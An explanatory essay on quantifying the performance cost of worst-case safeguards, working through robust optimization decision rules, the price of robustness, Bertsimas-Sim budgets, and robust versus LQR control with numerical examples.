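# Measuring what worst-case safeguards cost, from robust control to frontier AI

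## Designing for the worst case and what it is compared with

A safeguard is any mechanism that limits what a system does in order to prevent harm. For example, a light curtain on a factory press stops the press when something breaks its beam. Emergency braking in cars works on the same principle, as do the filters that make an AI model decline certain requests. Safeguards also interrupt useful work. The press stops even if only a loose sleeve or a scrap of packaging breaks the beam, and every stop reduces output. Mathematicians, control engineers, car makers and AI companies have all tried to quantify this kind of loss, but they have measured different things.

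How wasteful a safeguard looks depends mostly on what it is compared with. If a factory owner compares a press guarded by a light curtain with an unguarded press on an ordinary day, the curtain looks like pure loss. On a day when a hand is in the way, the same comparison strongly favors the curtain. Compared with a better-tuned curtain that ignores packaging, the owner's curtain looks wasteful on any day.

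Most of the vocabulary comes from robust optimization, the branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that still work when the data differ from the forecast. The *nominal case* is the conditions the designer expects. The *uncertainty set* is the range of conditions under which a design must still work. The *worst case* is the condition in that set under which a given design performs worst, so two designs can have different worst cases. The set usually doesn't include probabilities. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007) contrast robust optimization with stochastic optimization, which starts from a probability distribution. They also describe a "budget of uncertainty", which lets the designer enlarge or shrink the set to trade protection against performance.

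Protecting against everything in the set suits some problems better than others. In *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization*, Goerigk and Schöbel (2015) give the example of a bridge, which must withstand whatever traffic crosses it. A railway timetable that guaranteed every announced time would need buffers so large that nobody could use it.

### Three designs under three rules

Suppose a designer has three options. Design A has no protection, B has some and C has a lot. The table gives what each earns in normal, bad and extreme conditions, in arbitrary units, with the probability of each condition in brackets.

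| Design | Normal (0.95) | Bad (0.04) | Extreme (0.01) | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | −100 | 95.6 | −100 | 150 |
| B | 92 | 70 | 30 | 90.5 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 50 | 74.55 | 50 | 25 |

A designer who trusts the probabilities can weight each payoff by its probability and add the results. For A that gives 0.95 × 100 + 0.04 × 40 − 0.01 × 100 = 95.6, the highest of the three, so this expected-value rule selects the unprotected design. The result depends heavily on the 1% probability of the extreme condition. If that probability were above about 4.7%, with the increase taken from the probability of normal conditions, B would have a higher expected value than A. C would overtake B only at about 44%.

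The best-worst-case rule, also known as maximin, ignores the probabilities. The designer finds the lowest payoff in each row and picks the design for which it is highest, which is C with 50. This is very cautious. If B's payoff in extreme conditions were 49 instead of 30, the rule would still select C, even though C yields 17 units less on nearly every day and only one unit more on the rarest days. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, raise the same objection in the context of infrastructure planning. If there is one disaster in which every plan does badly, a planner who minimises the worst-case cost will choose based on that disaster alone, even when the plans hardly differ in it.

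Regret is meant to repair this. It is the shortfall from the best choice one could have made had the true conditions been known. For design *x* in condition *i*,

regret(*x*, *i*) = (highest payoff of any available design in *i*) − (payoff of *x* in *i*).

The highest payoffs in the three conditions are 100, 70 and 50. A therefore has regrets of 0, 30 and 150; B has 8, 0 and 20; and C has 25, 0 and 0. A designer who wants to minimize the maximum regret chooses B, whose largest regret is 20. Anderson and Zachary compared this rule with the worst-cost rule on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3286 with the regret rule and 0.3429 with the worst-cost rule. This reduction of about 4% is modest and comes from a toy problem, but it is in the direction the argument predicts.

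Planners like both probability-free rules because they don't have to defend a probability such as 0.01, but the rules still require judgement about which scenarios to list. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner is choosing *n* continuous quantities in a suitably convex problem, at most *n* + 1 of the listed scenarios determine the answer. With a single quantity to choose, at most two scenarios matter, and the rest could be removed without changing the answer. Planners therefore have to argue about which few extreme scenarios belong on the list instead of about probabilities. In the table, if someone deletes the extreme column, B does at least as well as C in every remaining condition, so there is no longer a reason to prefer C.

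### Price, gap and misdirected protection

The same table separates three quantities that people often run together under the word "conservative".

The *price of robustness* is the performance lost in normal conditions by choosing a protected design over the best unprotected one. A earns 100 in normal conditions and C earns 75, so the price of C is 25. The price of B is 8. This loss may be unavoidable. If no design can earn 50 in extreme conditions and more than 75 in normal ones, every design that earns 50 in extreme conditions loses at least 25 in normal ones.

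That condition needs checking, because a designer who looks only at the worst case has no reason to check it. Suppose a variant of C has payoffs of 85, 70 and 50. Its worst payoff equals C's, so the best-worst-case rule ranks them equally, yet the variant's price is 15. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) treats this as a general problem, because most solution methods aim only at worst-case optimality and can return designs that are needlessly poor in other cases. In a facility-location example, methods that also compared the designs outside the worst case found significantly better ones. Part of a measured price can therefore come from careless design.

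The *conservatism gap* is the difference between the worst performance an analysis can guarantee and the worst that can actually occur. C never earns less than 50 in the listed conditions. If the designer's analysis is too coarse to show this and can guarantee only 35, the gap is 15. Better analysis can remove the gap without changing the design or what it earns.

Engineers who write software for aircraft and cars need to know the longest time a program can take, since a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. *WCET Basics*, from the Hamburg University of Technology, explains that they cannot in general compute this time, because a method that did so for every program would also determine whether every program eventually stops, which is provably impossible. They instead use an upper bound, which must never fall below the true maximum. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation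 on Multicore Systems* (2025) tightens such bounds for processor cores that share a cache, a small fast memory in which one core's data can push out another's. Its method counts the possible delays by examining how the parallel tasks use the cache, region by region, which lowers the guaranteed time without changing how the program runs.

For some systems, researchers can directly map the gap between guaranteed and actual performance. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) plots, state by state, the difference between a guaranteed limit on how far a controller strays from optimal performance and how far it actually strays. The paper attributes this difference to its reliance on the worst case. More often, the true worst case is unknown, and engineers can only place it between the worst behaviour found in testing and the guarantee.

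A gap between the actual worst case and the one that can be proved can also raise the measured price of robustness. Suppose a regulator demands a guaranteed payoff of 45. C meets that standard, but the designer can't prove it and so switches to a heavier design that earns, say, 60 in normal conditions. The measured price of robustness is then 40, and readers of the accounts can't tell that 15 of it comes from weak analysis.

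The remaining quantity is the loss from guarding against the wrong worst case. Suppose conditions arise that are not in the table, where A earns 60, B earns 55 and C earns −20. C's owner is then 80 units worse off than A's. Neither earlier figure reflects this loss. C still gives up 25 units in normal conditions, and its guarantee was correct for the conditions it covered.

*Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) works out cases of this kind for a very simple control system. One controller was guaranteed to keep the system stable under all conditions in a chosen uncertainty set, while a rival accepted a small chance of failure inside the set and did better outside it. In one case, the set contained the true conditions with probability 0.91, and the guaranteed controller went unstable with probability 2.3%, 112 times the rival's rate. In another, the set contained the true conditions with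 probability 0.99, and the guaranteed controller was about 22,000 times as likely as the rival to go unstable. These constructed examples show that the guaranteed controller can be the riskier one, but not how often this happens.

### How the baseline changes the figure

Every figure so far depended on a choice of what to compare with. For design C alone, the table supports all of these:

| Comparison | Result for C |
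|---|---|
| With A, both in normal conditions | 25 lost |
| With B, both in normal conditions | 17 lost |
| With A, averaged over the three conditions | 21.05 lost |
| C in its worst case, with A in normal conditions | 50 lost |
| With the best design for extreme conditions, both in extreme conditions | 0 lost |
| With A, both in extreme conditions | 150 gained |

Two of these rows correspond to published definitions of the same term. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues, 2025) defines the price of robustness as the loss of performance in the nominal scenario, which gives 25. Goerigk and Schöbel report that the usual definition is a ratio, the robust design's worst-case value divided by the best nominal value. For C that is 50 over 100, so half the value appears to be lost. But this ratio includes the effect of the extreme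 conditions themselves, in which no available design earns more than 50. A reader who sees a "price of robustness" given as a percentage needs to check which definition it uses.

Goerigk and Schöbel also call the usual measure a "rather pessimistic view" because it assumes that the unprotected design will meet the conditions it was built for. If it doesn't, the protected design may save money. The inventory simulations that Bertsimas and colleagues describe support this. Robust ordering performed about as well as the standard probabilistic method when the planner knew the exact distribution of demand. When the planner knew only the mean and variance, robust ordering did 10 to 13% better as demand became more variable. Goerigk and Schöbel conclude that there is no "golden rule" for fairly evaluating a robust design, and the later work covered here doesn't supply one.

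The baseline also changes when the set of options changes. If someone invents an unprotected design that earns 110 in normal conditions, the price of C rises from 25 to 35 even though C has not changed. With regret, adding an option that is itself rejected can change the choice between two others. Suppose the original options are joined by a design D, with payoffs of 20, 60 and 60. D is rejected because its largest regret is 80, but it raises the best attainable payoff in extreme conditions from 50 to 60. This raises B's largest regret from 20 to 30 and leaves C's at 25, so the smallest-maximum-regret rule now favours C over B.

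Theorists call the principle that the regret rule breaks *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this failure as well known. The study of such rules by their formal properties goes back at least to Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). Anderson and Zachary prove that someone can make the regret rule choose any option that is strictly best in at least one scenario by adding a suitably designed extra option. They note that Britain's National Grid has used regret analysis in its yearly decisions on which network reinforcements to start, and warn that a bidder could exploit the weakness where firms compete to have their projects chosen. The best-worst-case and expected-value rules don't have this weakness, at least in this form, and still select C and A respectively when D is on the list.

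### What a price leaves out

Even with the baseline fixed, the price of robustness measures only what a design gives up in normal conditions, not the protection it gains. A badly built design with payoffs of 75, 40 and −100 has a price of 25, the same as C, but protects against nothing. The difference between the two appears only in the other columns, which the price by definition leaves out.

Schwientek and colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute for industrial mathematics and the chemical company BASF designed a distillation column to separate methanol from methyl formate under uncertain load, feed composition and physical properties, using 28 scenarios. They compared the operating costs of robust and nominal designs with equal capital cost. For expensive columns, the robust design cost no more to run in the nominal scenario than one designed for that scenario alone. For cheaper columns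 it cost more to run, and below a certain budget no robust design existed.

The protection shows up only in a separate test, in which the team took five nominal designs and adjusted their operating settings to each of the 28 scenarios. Each design met both its promised cost and its required specifications in only 11 to 13 scenarios. In 7 to 15 scenarios, depending on the design, no adjustment could meet the specifications. So at the expensive end, designing for the worst case provided a good deal of protection at a price of zero. The value of that protection to the plant's owner is harder to judge, because the scenarios are the corners and midpoints of a box of possible values, and the count gives a rare corner the same weight as a common one.

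## The price of robustness in optimization

Much industrial planning takes the form of a linear program. A planner chooses quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to maximize a total such as profit while keeping weighted sums of those quantities within limits. The weights, or coefficients, are data such as the steel needed per unit of each product, and planners often have only estimates of them.

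Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required a plan to stay within its limits for every value the coefficients could take in given sets. If each coefficient has its own interval, this means assuming that all of them take their most damaging values at once. Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, objected that such plans "give up too much of optimality". Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, gave as the reason that random errors are very unlikely to all be at their worst together. Soyster's plan gives up performance every day to guard against that case. If 200 coefficients have independent errors, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all 200 are off in the harmful direction is about 1 in 10^60.

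### Small errors in an optimal plan

Planners could instead ignore small errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how safe that is on 90 problems from NETLIB, a well-known collection of linear programs. They treated coefficients such as −8.598819 as uncertain measurements and left simple numbers such as 1 unchanged. When they changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01%, the supposedly optimal solution broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit in 13 problems. For errors of 1%, their table of affected problems, reproduced in Delage's *A short introduction to robust optimization*, has 27 entries.

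PILOT4, one of the 13, shows how such small errors do so much damage. One of its constraints requires a sum to be at least 23.4, and the optimal solution meets this limit exactly. In that sum, positive terms totaling about 105,000 nearly cancel negative terms of about the same total, so a 0.1% error in the coefficients of the negative terms can change the sum by about 105, more than four times the limit. Optimal solutions are often fragile in this way because they leave no slack in the limits that matter. They also tend to rely on the activities that look best in the data, including those that look good only because of an error.

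In an example from Delage, a company makes drugs from an active agent that it can extract from either of two raw materials. On the nominal data, the best plan uses only the second material and earns $8,820. If that material yields 2% less agent than expected, profit falls by 22%, to $6,889. If the plan must allow for errors of 2% in the second material's yield and 0.5% in the first's, the best plan uses only the first material and guarantees $8,295, so the price of robustness is 6%. The nominal plan uses the second material because its agent costs $9,995 per gram instead of $10,000, a saving of 0.05%, even though its yield is four times as uncertain.

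Ben-Tal and Nemirovski computed solutions to the NETLIB problems that tolerate coefficient errors of 0.1%, and none worsened the objective by more than 1%. They tried both Soyster's intervals and ellipsoids, which are rounded sets that leave out the corners where many coefficients are at their worst together. The two gave similar results, so full interval protection doesn't always worsen the objective much.

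Using intervals instead of an ellipsoid sacrificed more performance in the design of a 40-ring antenna, where the aim was to limit the signal in unwanted directions. The best guaranteed level of this stray signal was 0.110 with intervals and 0.065 with an ellipsoid, although both designs withstood the same random errors. However, ellipsoids make the problem nonlinear, which is especially inconvenient when some decisions are yes-or-no.

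### A budget for errors

Bertsimas and Sim found a way to reduce the protection while keeping the problem linear. In a constraint Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *b* with *n* uncertain coefficients, each coefficient lies between *a*ⱼ − *â*ⱼ and *a*ⱼ + *â*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is the nominal value and *â*ⱼ the largest possible error. The planner picks a budget Γ (gamma) between 0 and *n*. The plan must satisfy the constraint whenever any Γ or fewer of the coefficients differ from their nominal values.

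An error in coefficient *j* can add at most *â*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ| to the left-hand side. The plan therefore needs a reserve equal to the Γ largest of these amounts, and the constraint becomes

Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + β(*x*, Γ) ≤ *b*, where β(*x*, Γ) is the sum of the Γ largest values of *â*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ|.

Suppose a planner loads four crates with nominal weights of 20, 22, 25 and 28 kg, each of which may be up to 10% heavier. The largest errors are then 2.0, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8 kg. The planner holds back 2.8 kg of capacity with Γ = 1, 5.3 kg with Γ = 2, and 9.5 kg with Γ = 4, which is Soyster's full protection. Γ can also be fractional. With Γ = 2.5, the planner holds back the two largest errors plus half of the third largest, or 6.4 kg.

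The complication is that the plan itself determines which errors are the largest. Writing a separate constraint for every possible selection is hopeless, since there are more than 10^38 ways to pick 34 coefficients out of 200. Bertsimas and Sim get around this with duality, the theorem that the maximum of one linear program equals the minimum of a related one. For a fixed plan, selecting the Γ largest errors is itself a small linear program, and its dual gives the same reserve as the minimum of

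Γ*z* + Σ *p*ⱼ, subject to *z* + *p*ⱼ ≥ *â*ⱼ|*x*ⱼ| for every *j*, with *z* and every *p*ⱼ at least 0.

Here *z* is a threshold, and *p*ⱼ is the amount by which error *j* exceeds it. For the crates with Γ = 2, a threshold of 2.2 leaves excesses of 0.6 and 0.3, so the reserve is 2 × 2.2 + 0.9 = 5.3, as before. Any *z* and *p*ⱼ that satisfy the inequalities give at least the true reserve, so the planner can replace β with Γ*z* + Σ *p*ⱼ and solve for *z*, the *p*ⱼ and the plan together. Two more linear inequalities per quantity replace the absolute values, which makes every expression linear. The method also works for yes-or-no decisions.

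The plan is certain to satisfy the constraint if no more than Γ coefficients change. In practice all of them may be somewhat wrong, so Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability of a violation in that case. They assume that the errors are independent and symmetric around zero. Many errors then cancel, and their typical total grows like √*n* instead of *n*. The bound is approximately

1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√*n*),

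where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For *n* = 200 and Γ = 34, this gives (34 − 1)/14.14 = 2.33, and 1 − Φ(2.33) is about 0.01. Protecting fully against 17% of the coefficients thus keeps the probability of a violation near 1%. The more uncertain coefficients a constraint has, the smaller the share that needs protection. For the same 1%, Γ must be 5 out of 5, 8.2 out of 10, 24.3 out of 100 and 105 out of 2,000. The bound applies to each constraint separately, so a plan with many constraints can have a considerably higher chance of breaking at least one of them.

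### The knapsack experiment

Bertsimas and Sim tried the method on a knapsack problem, in which a planner loads the most valuable cargo possible without exceeding a weight limit. They generated 200 items, with nominal weights drawn at random from 20 to 29 and values from 16 to 77, and set the limit at 4,000. The true weight of each item could differ from the nominal weight by up to 10%. These are some of their results:

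| Γ | Bound on the probability of overload | Value loaded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no protection) | – | 5,592 | – |
| 2.8 | 44.9% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 14.1 | 17.6% | 5,557 | 0.63% |
| 25.5 | 4.19% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.571% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 48.1 | 0.0435% | 5,481 | 1.98% |
| 59.4 | 0.00182% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |
| Full protection | 0 | 5,283 | 5.5% |

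The loss rises almost in a straight line, by about 0.04% of the cargo's value per unit of Γ. The probability of overload falls much faster, like the tail of a bell curve. Giving up the first 1.54% of the value lowers the bound on that probability from nearly one half to less than 0.6%. Going from there to full protection gives up about another 4% of the value and lowers the probability by less than 0.6 percentage points.

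Whether the later increases in Γ are worthwhile depends on how bad an overload would be. If we treat the bound as the actual probability, raising Γ from 25.5 to 36.8 gives up 25 units of value and reduces the risk by 3.6 percentage points, which is worthwhile if an overload would cause a loss of more than about 690 units. Raising Γ to 48.1 gives up another 25 units but is worthwhile only if the loss would exceed about 4,700. For the step to 59.4, the threshold is about 60,000, or eleven times the value of the cargo. That step could still be sensible if an overloaded ship might sink.

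The curve isn't always this favorable. Bertsimas and Sim also applied the method to PILOT4 with errors of up to 2%. Full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Accepting a 2.3% chance of violation reduced this loss only to 6.90%, and accepting a 16% chance reduced it only to 6.51%. They attribute this to the small number of uncertain coefficients, at most 29 per constraint, which leaves less room for errors to cancel.

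Full protection was unhelpful in their portfolio experiment. An investor chose among 150 stocks with independent returns, and the stocks with higher expected returns were riskier. Without protection, the method put all the money into the stock with the highest expected return, 20%, and returns in 10,000 simulations ranged from a loss of 8.9% to a gain of 48.9%. With Γ = 20, it spread the money over all the stocks. The expected return fell to 16.8%, but the worst simulated return was a gain of 12.5%.

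With Γ = 45, the method again put everything into one stock, this time the one with the best guaranteed return. The expected return dropped to 15.0%, the worst simulated return improved only to 12.7%, and the standard deviation rose from 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Diversification works because some stocks do well when others do badly, so it doesn't help in a worst case where every stock does badly at once.

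### What the price depends on

A price of robustness means little without a description of the uncertainty set. For PILOT4, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski put the price at no more than 1%, while Bertsimas and Sim put it at about 7%. These figures are consistent because Bertsimas and Sim allowed for errors twenty times as large.

The shape of the uncertainty set matters too. In the survey covered earlier, Bertsimas and colleagues built portfolios from ten assets, using 300 months of past returns. They compared three kinds of uncertainty set with an exact probabilistic method that minimized the chance of a loss for a given expected return. When future returns followed the historical distribution, the exact method did best, but it beat two of the robust methods by at most 2 to 3 percentage points of loss probability. The method with a budget like Γ looked overly cautious. When they changed every return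 at random by up to 2%, at least one robust method beat the exact one at each return level they tested. The budget method's results hardly changed, so an investor who compared the methods only under the historical distribution would have rejected the one that held up best. This was a single random trial, although they describe it as typical.

The probability bound assumes that errors are independent and symmetric, which the guarantee behind it does not require. In the knapsack problem, no item can be more than 2.9 units too heavy, so at Γ = 36.8 the reserve is at most about 107 units. Suppose a miscalibrated scale has made every item 3% heavier than declared, well within the 10% that the planner allowed for. The cargo is then about 117 units heavier than planned, which exceeds the reserve even though the bound put the probability of overload below 0.6%. Someone who set the errors deliberately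 could cause a much larger overload.

Bertsimas and Sim have a partial answer to this. If a few common causes drive all the errors, the planner can model the causes and use Γ to count them instead of the coefficients. The same bound then applies, with *n* as the number of causes. But most of the benefit of partial protection came from having many independent errors. With five causes, keeping the probability of a violation below 1% requires Γ = 5, which is full protection. A planner who knows about the dependence can handle it correctly, but has to accept a worse objective value.

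The nominal optimum can also be a misleading baseline, because sometimes nobody can achieve it. In theory, the best 40-ring antenna had a stray signal of 0.018, compared with 0.065 for the robust ellipsoid design. Reaching 0.018 would require setting the strength of each ring exactly, which manufacturers can't do. When Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 copies of the nominal antenna with random errors of up to 0.1%, the stray signal ranged from 97 to 536. The robust design stayed between 0.0653 and 0.0657. Using 0.018 as the baseline therefore makes the robust design look more than three times worse than the nominal one, although only the robust design works in practice.

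The knapsack baseline has a milder form of the same defect. The unprotected cargo fills the hold almost exactly, so with symmetric errors it would be too heavy about half the time and would achieve its value of 5,592 only the other half. A fairer comparison would subtract a penalty for overloads from the unprotected plan's value, but this requires choosing the size of the penalty, and the price of robustness was meant to avoid the need for that choice.

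### Uncertainty about whole distributions

Another reply is to drop the assumption that the planner knows the distribution of errors. In *distributionally robust optimization*, the planner considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the plan with the best expected result under the least favorable one. In one example from Delage, the set contains all distributions whose means and covariances are close to the estimated ones. Such a set can include distributions in which errors are lopsided or tend to occur together. The method also takes some account of probability, so a single extreme outcome doesn't determine the plan by itself.

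Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, applied this idea to a standard control problem. A controller has to steer a system using noisy measurements, and pays a cost both for deviations and for the effort of correcting them. The usual method assumes that the noise follows a known normal distribution. Their robust version allows any noise distribution within a distance ρ of the nominal one, subject to some conditions, and minimizes the expected cost under the worst of them. They then compared the two controllers using two measures:

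- The *nominal gap* is the extra expected cost of the robust controller when the nominal distribution is correct.
- The *worst-case gap* is the expected cost of the nominal controller under the distribution that is worst for it, minus the expected cost of the robust controller under the distribution that is worst for that one.

The nominal gap is a price of robustness, and the worst-case gap measures the protection gained. In ten randomly generated problems, the team increased ρ from 0 to 10. The worst-case gap grew dramatically as the set grew, while the nominal gap stayed small, which they found surprising. The results were similar for two measures of the distance between distributions.

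Neither gap can be negative, because each controller is by definition the best one under its own criterion, so the only evidence is how much the gaps differ in size. The structure of the problem probably explains much of that difference. Taşkesen and colleagues prove that the worst distribution in the set is also normal, but with more noise, so the robust controller is an ordinary controller tuned for noisier conditions. In the standard theory, the rule that turns an estimate of the system's state into an action doesn't depend on the noise, so the two controllers differ only in how they estimate the state. Taşkesen and colleagues therefore recommend a simple safeguard of increasing the assumed noise and then using the ordinary method.

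These results do not justify expecting such a small nominal gap everywhere. The test problems were tiny, with two-dimensional systems and two time steps. The set of distributions also excluded noise that is correlated from one step to the next, such as a steady crosswind that pushes an aircraft the same way for several minutes. Including such distributions would enlarge the set and could increase the nominal gap, but the experiment does not show by how much.

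## Conservatism in robust control

A feedback controller repeatedly measures what a system is doing and corrects it. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and an autopilot for an aircraft's height and speed. The designer works from a model of how the system's *state*, such as its position and speed, responds to the controller's actions and to disturbances such as gusts of wind. Both the model and the designer's expectations about the disturbances may be wrong.

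Engineers have two standard ways of handling disturbances. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) assumes that disturbances are random and independent from one moment to the next. It minimizes the average of a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. *H-infinity control* assumes that disturbances follow whatever pattern does the most damage for their size. That pattern is often persistent, like the steady crosswind that Taşkesen and colleagues excluded from their set of distributions. A small example shows how much guarding against such a pattern can worsen performance.

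### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a boat is *x* metres off course. In each time step the controller makes a correction *u* and the water adds a disturbance *w*, so the next deviation is

*x*′ = *x* + *u* + *w*.

The controller follows the rule *u* = −*kx*. With *k* = 0.5 it corrects half of the deviation in each step, and with *k* = 1 all of it. The cost of a step is *x*² + *u*², which equals (1 + *k*²)*x*².

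Substituting the rule gives *x*′ = (1 − *k*)*x* + *w*. If the disturbances are random with variance 1, the variance *v* of the deviation settles where *v* = (1 − *k*)²*v* + 1. The average cost is therefore

(1 + *k*²) / (1 − (1 − *k*)²).

This is lowest at *k* = 0.618, the LQR choice, where it equals 1.618.

For *k* up to 1, the most damaging disturbance of a given average strength is a constant push. If *w* = 1 in every step, the deviation settles at 1/*k*, the controller pushes back with a force of 1, and the cost per step is 1 + 1/*k*². This is the squared worst-case gain, the highest possible ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance. It is lowest at *k* = 1, the H-infinity choice.

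| *k* | Average cost | Increase | Squared worst-case gain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (LQR) | 1.618 | – | 3.618 | – |
| 0.7 | 1.637 | 1.2% | 3.041 | 16% |
| 0.8 | 1.708 | 5.6% | 2.563 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 1.828 | 13% | 2.235 | 38% |
| 1 (H-infinity) | 2.000 | 24% | 2.000 | 45% |

So the H-infinity controller has a price of robustness of 24% and reduces the squared worst-case gain by 45%. As with the budget Γ, the first part of the protection requires the smallest sacrifice in performance. Setting *k* = 0.8 achieves about two thirds of the improvement with less than a quarter of the price of robustness, because the average cost hardly changes near its minimum while the worst-case gain is already falling steeply.

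Reacting even more strongly doesn't add protection. With *k* = 1.2, the boat overshoots its course in every step. The average cost rises to 2.54 and the squared worst-case gain to 3.81, both worse than with LQR.

At *k* = 1 each deviation equals the previous disturbance, so the cost is the same for random noise and for a constant push. The LQR controller has a lower cost under random noise and a much higher one under a constant push. When a disturbance mixes the two, their costs add in proportion to the squared strength of each part, and the H-infinity controller has the lower cost once the constant push accounts for more than about 19% of the total.

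### Which systems pay the most

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies the range between these two controllers. In its version of the problem, random noise and an adversary both disturb the system. The adversary can see the state, but is penalized by γ² for each unit of squared disturbance. When γ is very high, the adversary does almost nothing and the best controller is close to LQR. Lowering γ strengthens the adversary and makes the best controller more conservative. Below a minimum γ, no controller can keep the cost finite.

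They then measured the nominal loss, meaning the extra average cost of the cautious controller when there is only random noise. They proved upper and lower bounds on it that both shrink like 1/γ⁴ as γ grows. Their formulas can be checked on the boat, where the minimum γ² is 2. With γ² = 10 the controller uses *k* = 0.667 and the loss is 0.0070. With γ² = 20 it uses *k* = 0.641 and the loss is 0.0016, slightly less than a quarter as much. Mild protection therefore adds almost nothing to the average cost. However, the upper bound applies only when γ is far enough above its minimum, so it doesn't limit the loss from the strongest protection.

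The other terms in the bounds indicate which systems lose the most performance to robustness. The upper bound grows when the system has poor *controllability*, meaning the controller's actions have little effect on some part of the state. The lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the system even while the LQR controller is working.

Lee and colleagues illustrated the first effect with a system that has a position and a speed. The controller can change only the speed, which changes the position by a factor ρ in each step. As they raised ρ from 0.3 to 1.2, which gave the controller more influence over the position, the difference in cost between the LQR and robust controllers fell steadily. A follow-up paper, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), found a similar effect for measurement. The trade-off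 is also worse when sensors reveal little about part of the system's state, and poor sensors and poor controls make each other's effect worse. If robustness reduces performance too much, a designer may therefore do better to add a sensor or a stronger actuator than to accept less protection.

The 2022 experiments also included a simplified model of a Boeing 747's pitch and speed. Under purely random noise, the controller designed for average cost did best, and the one designed for a mixture of random and adversarial disturbances came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the mixed design beat the average-cost design, the H-infinity design and an older compromise between them. The drifting noise was between purely random and worst-case, as most real disturbances probably are. However, the experiment used only one linear model and one setting for each design.

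### When the system must stay within limits

Many controllers must also keep the state within fixed limits. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, asked what this costs when the designer knows the system only approximately. A controller that has to respect the limits despite errors in the model must stay some distance inside them. They define the *robustness cost gap* as

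*M* = (*J*(tightened limits) − *J*(true limits)) / *J*(true limits).

Here *J*(true limits) is the cost of the best controller designed with exact knowledge of the system, and *J*(tightened limits) is the cost of the best such controller that also keeps the extra distance. Both controllers run on the true system, so *M* measures only the performance lost to the margin. *J* is the square root of the average quadratic cost, which makes percentage losses look smaller. On this scale, the loss from the boat's H-infinity controller would be 11% instead of 24%.

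A controller designed from an imperfect model can lose more than *M*, because the model also misleads it about how best to act within the limits. Dean and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors, its total relative loss is at most

*M* + 4√2 (1 + *M*) *e s*,

where *e* is the size of the model error, weighted by how strongly the best controller acts, and *s* is the largest gain from disturbances to the state.

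*M* is zero when the errors are small enough that the best controller already stays inside the tightened limits. If the best controller reaches a limit, *M* is positive for any error at all. In the paper's example, a simple system with limits of ±8 on the state and ±4 on the control, the loss was close to zero for model errors of 0.03 or less, but no controller met the tightened limits for errors of 0.05 or more. The loss is undefined at those larger errors, so in this example knowing the system slightly better matters more than any choice of how cautious to be.

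The position of that edge depends partly on the analysis. The definition of *M* tightens the limits more than an actual design needs to, and Dean and colleagues computed provably safe controllers for the same example with errors of 0.1.

To learn more about how the system behaves, the controller must add random inputs and observe the result. The estimation error falls roughly as one over the square root of the amount of data, so reducing it from 0.05 to 0.03 would take about 2.8 times as much data. Tighter limits leave less room for these inputs, which slows the learning that would reduce the performance lost to the safeguard.

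### A robot arm with an uncertain motor

In the boat example, the model was exactly right and only the disturbances were uncertain. Errors in the model can be more dangerous. Lee and colleagues cite a 1978 result by the control theorist John Doyle that controllers tuned for average cost can be extremely fragile to small model errors when they rely on noisy measurements.

In *Finite Horizon Robust Synthesis Using Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Buch and Seiler (2020) designed controllers for a two-link robot arm that had to follow a five-second path. Unknown dynamics could alter the motor command at the second joint by up to 80%. Buch and Seiler represented these dynamics with an *integral quadratic constraint*, an inequality that the signals entering and leaving the unknown part must satisfy over time. Using this constraint instead of an exact description makes the calculation possible,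 but it may also allow behaviour that can't occur.

They compared a nominal controller, designed as if the model were exact, with a robust one. The figures below are guaranteed upper limits on the gain from disturbances and measurement noise to each result, so lower is better.

| Result | Model error | Nominal controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | None | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| Overall | Worst, up to 80% | 0.202 | 0.126 |
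| Control effort | None | 0.089 | 0.124 |
| Control effort | Worst, up to 80% | 0.202 | 0.126 |
| Final position error | None | 0.082 | 0.081 |
| Final position error | Worst, up to 80% | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Overall, the robust controller raised the nominal figure by 39% and lowered the worst-case figure by 38%. These percentages aren't comparable with the boat's, because here even the nominal figure is calculated for the most damaging disturbance.

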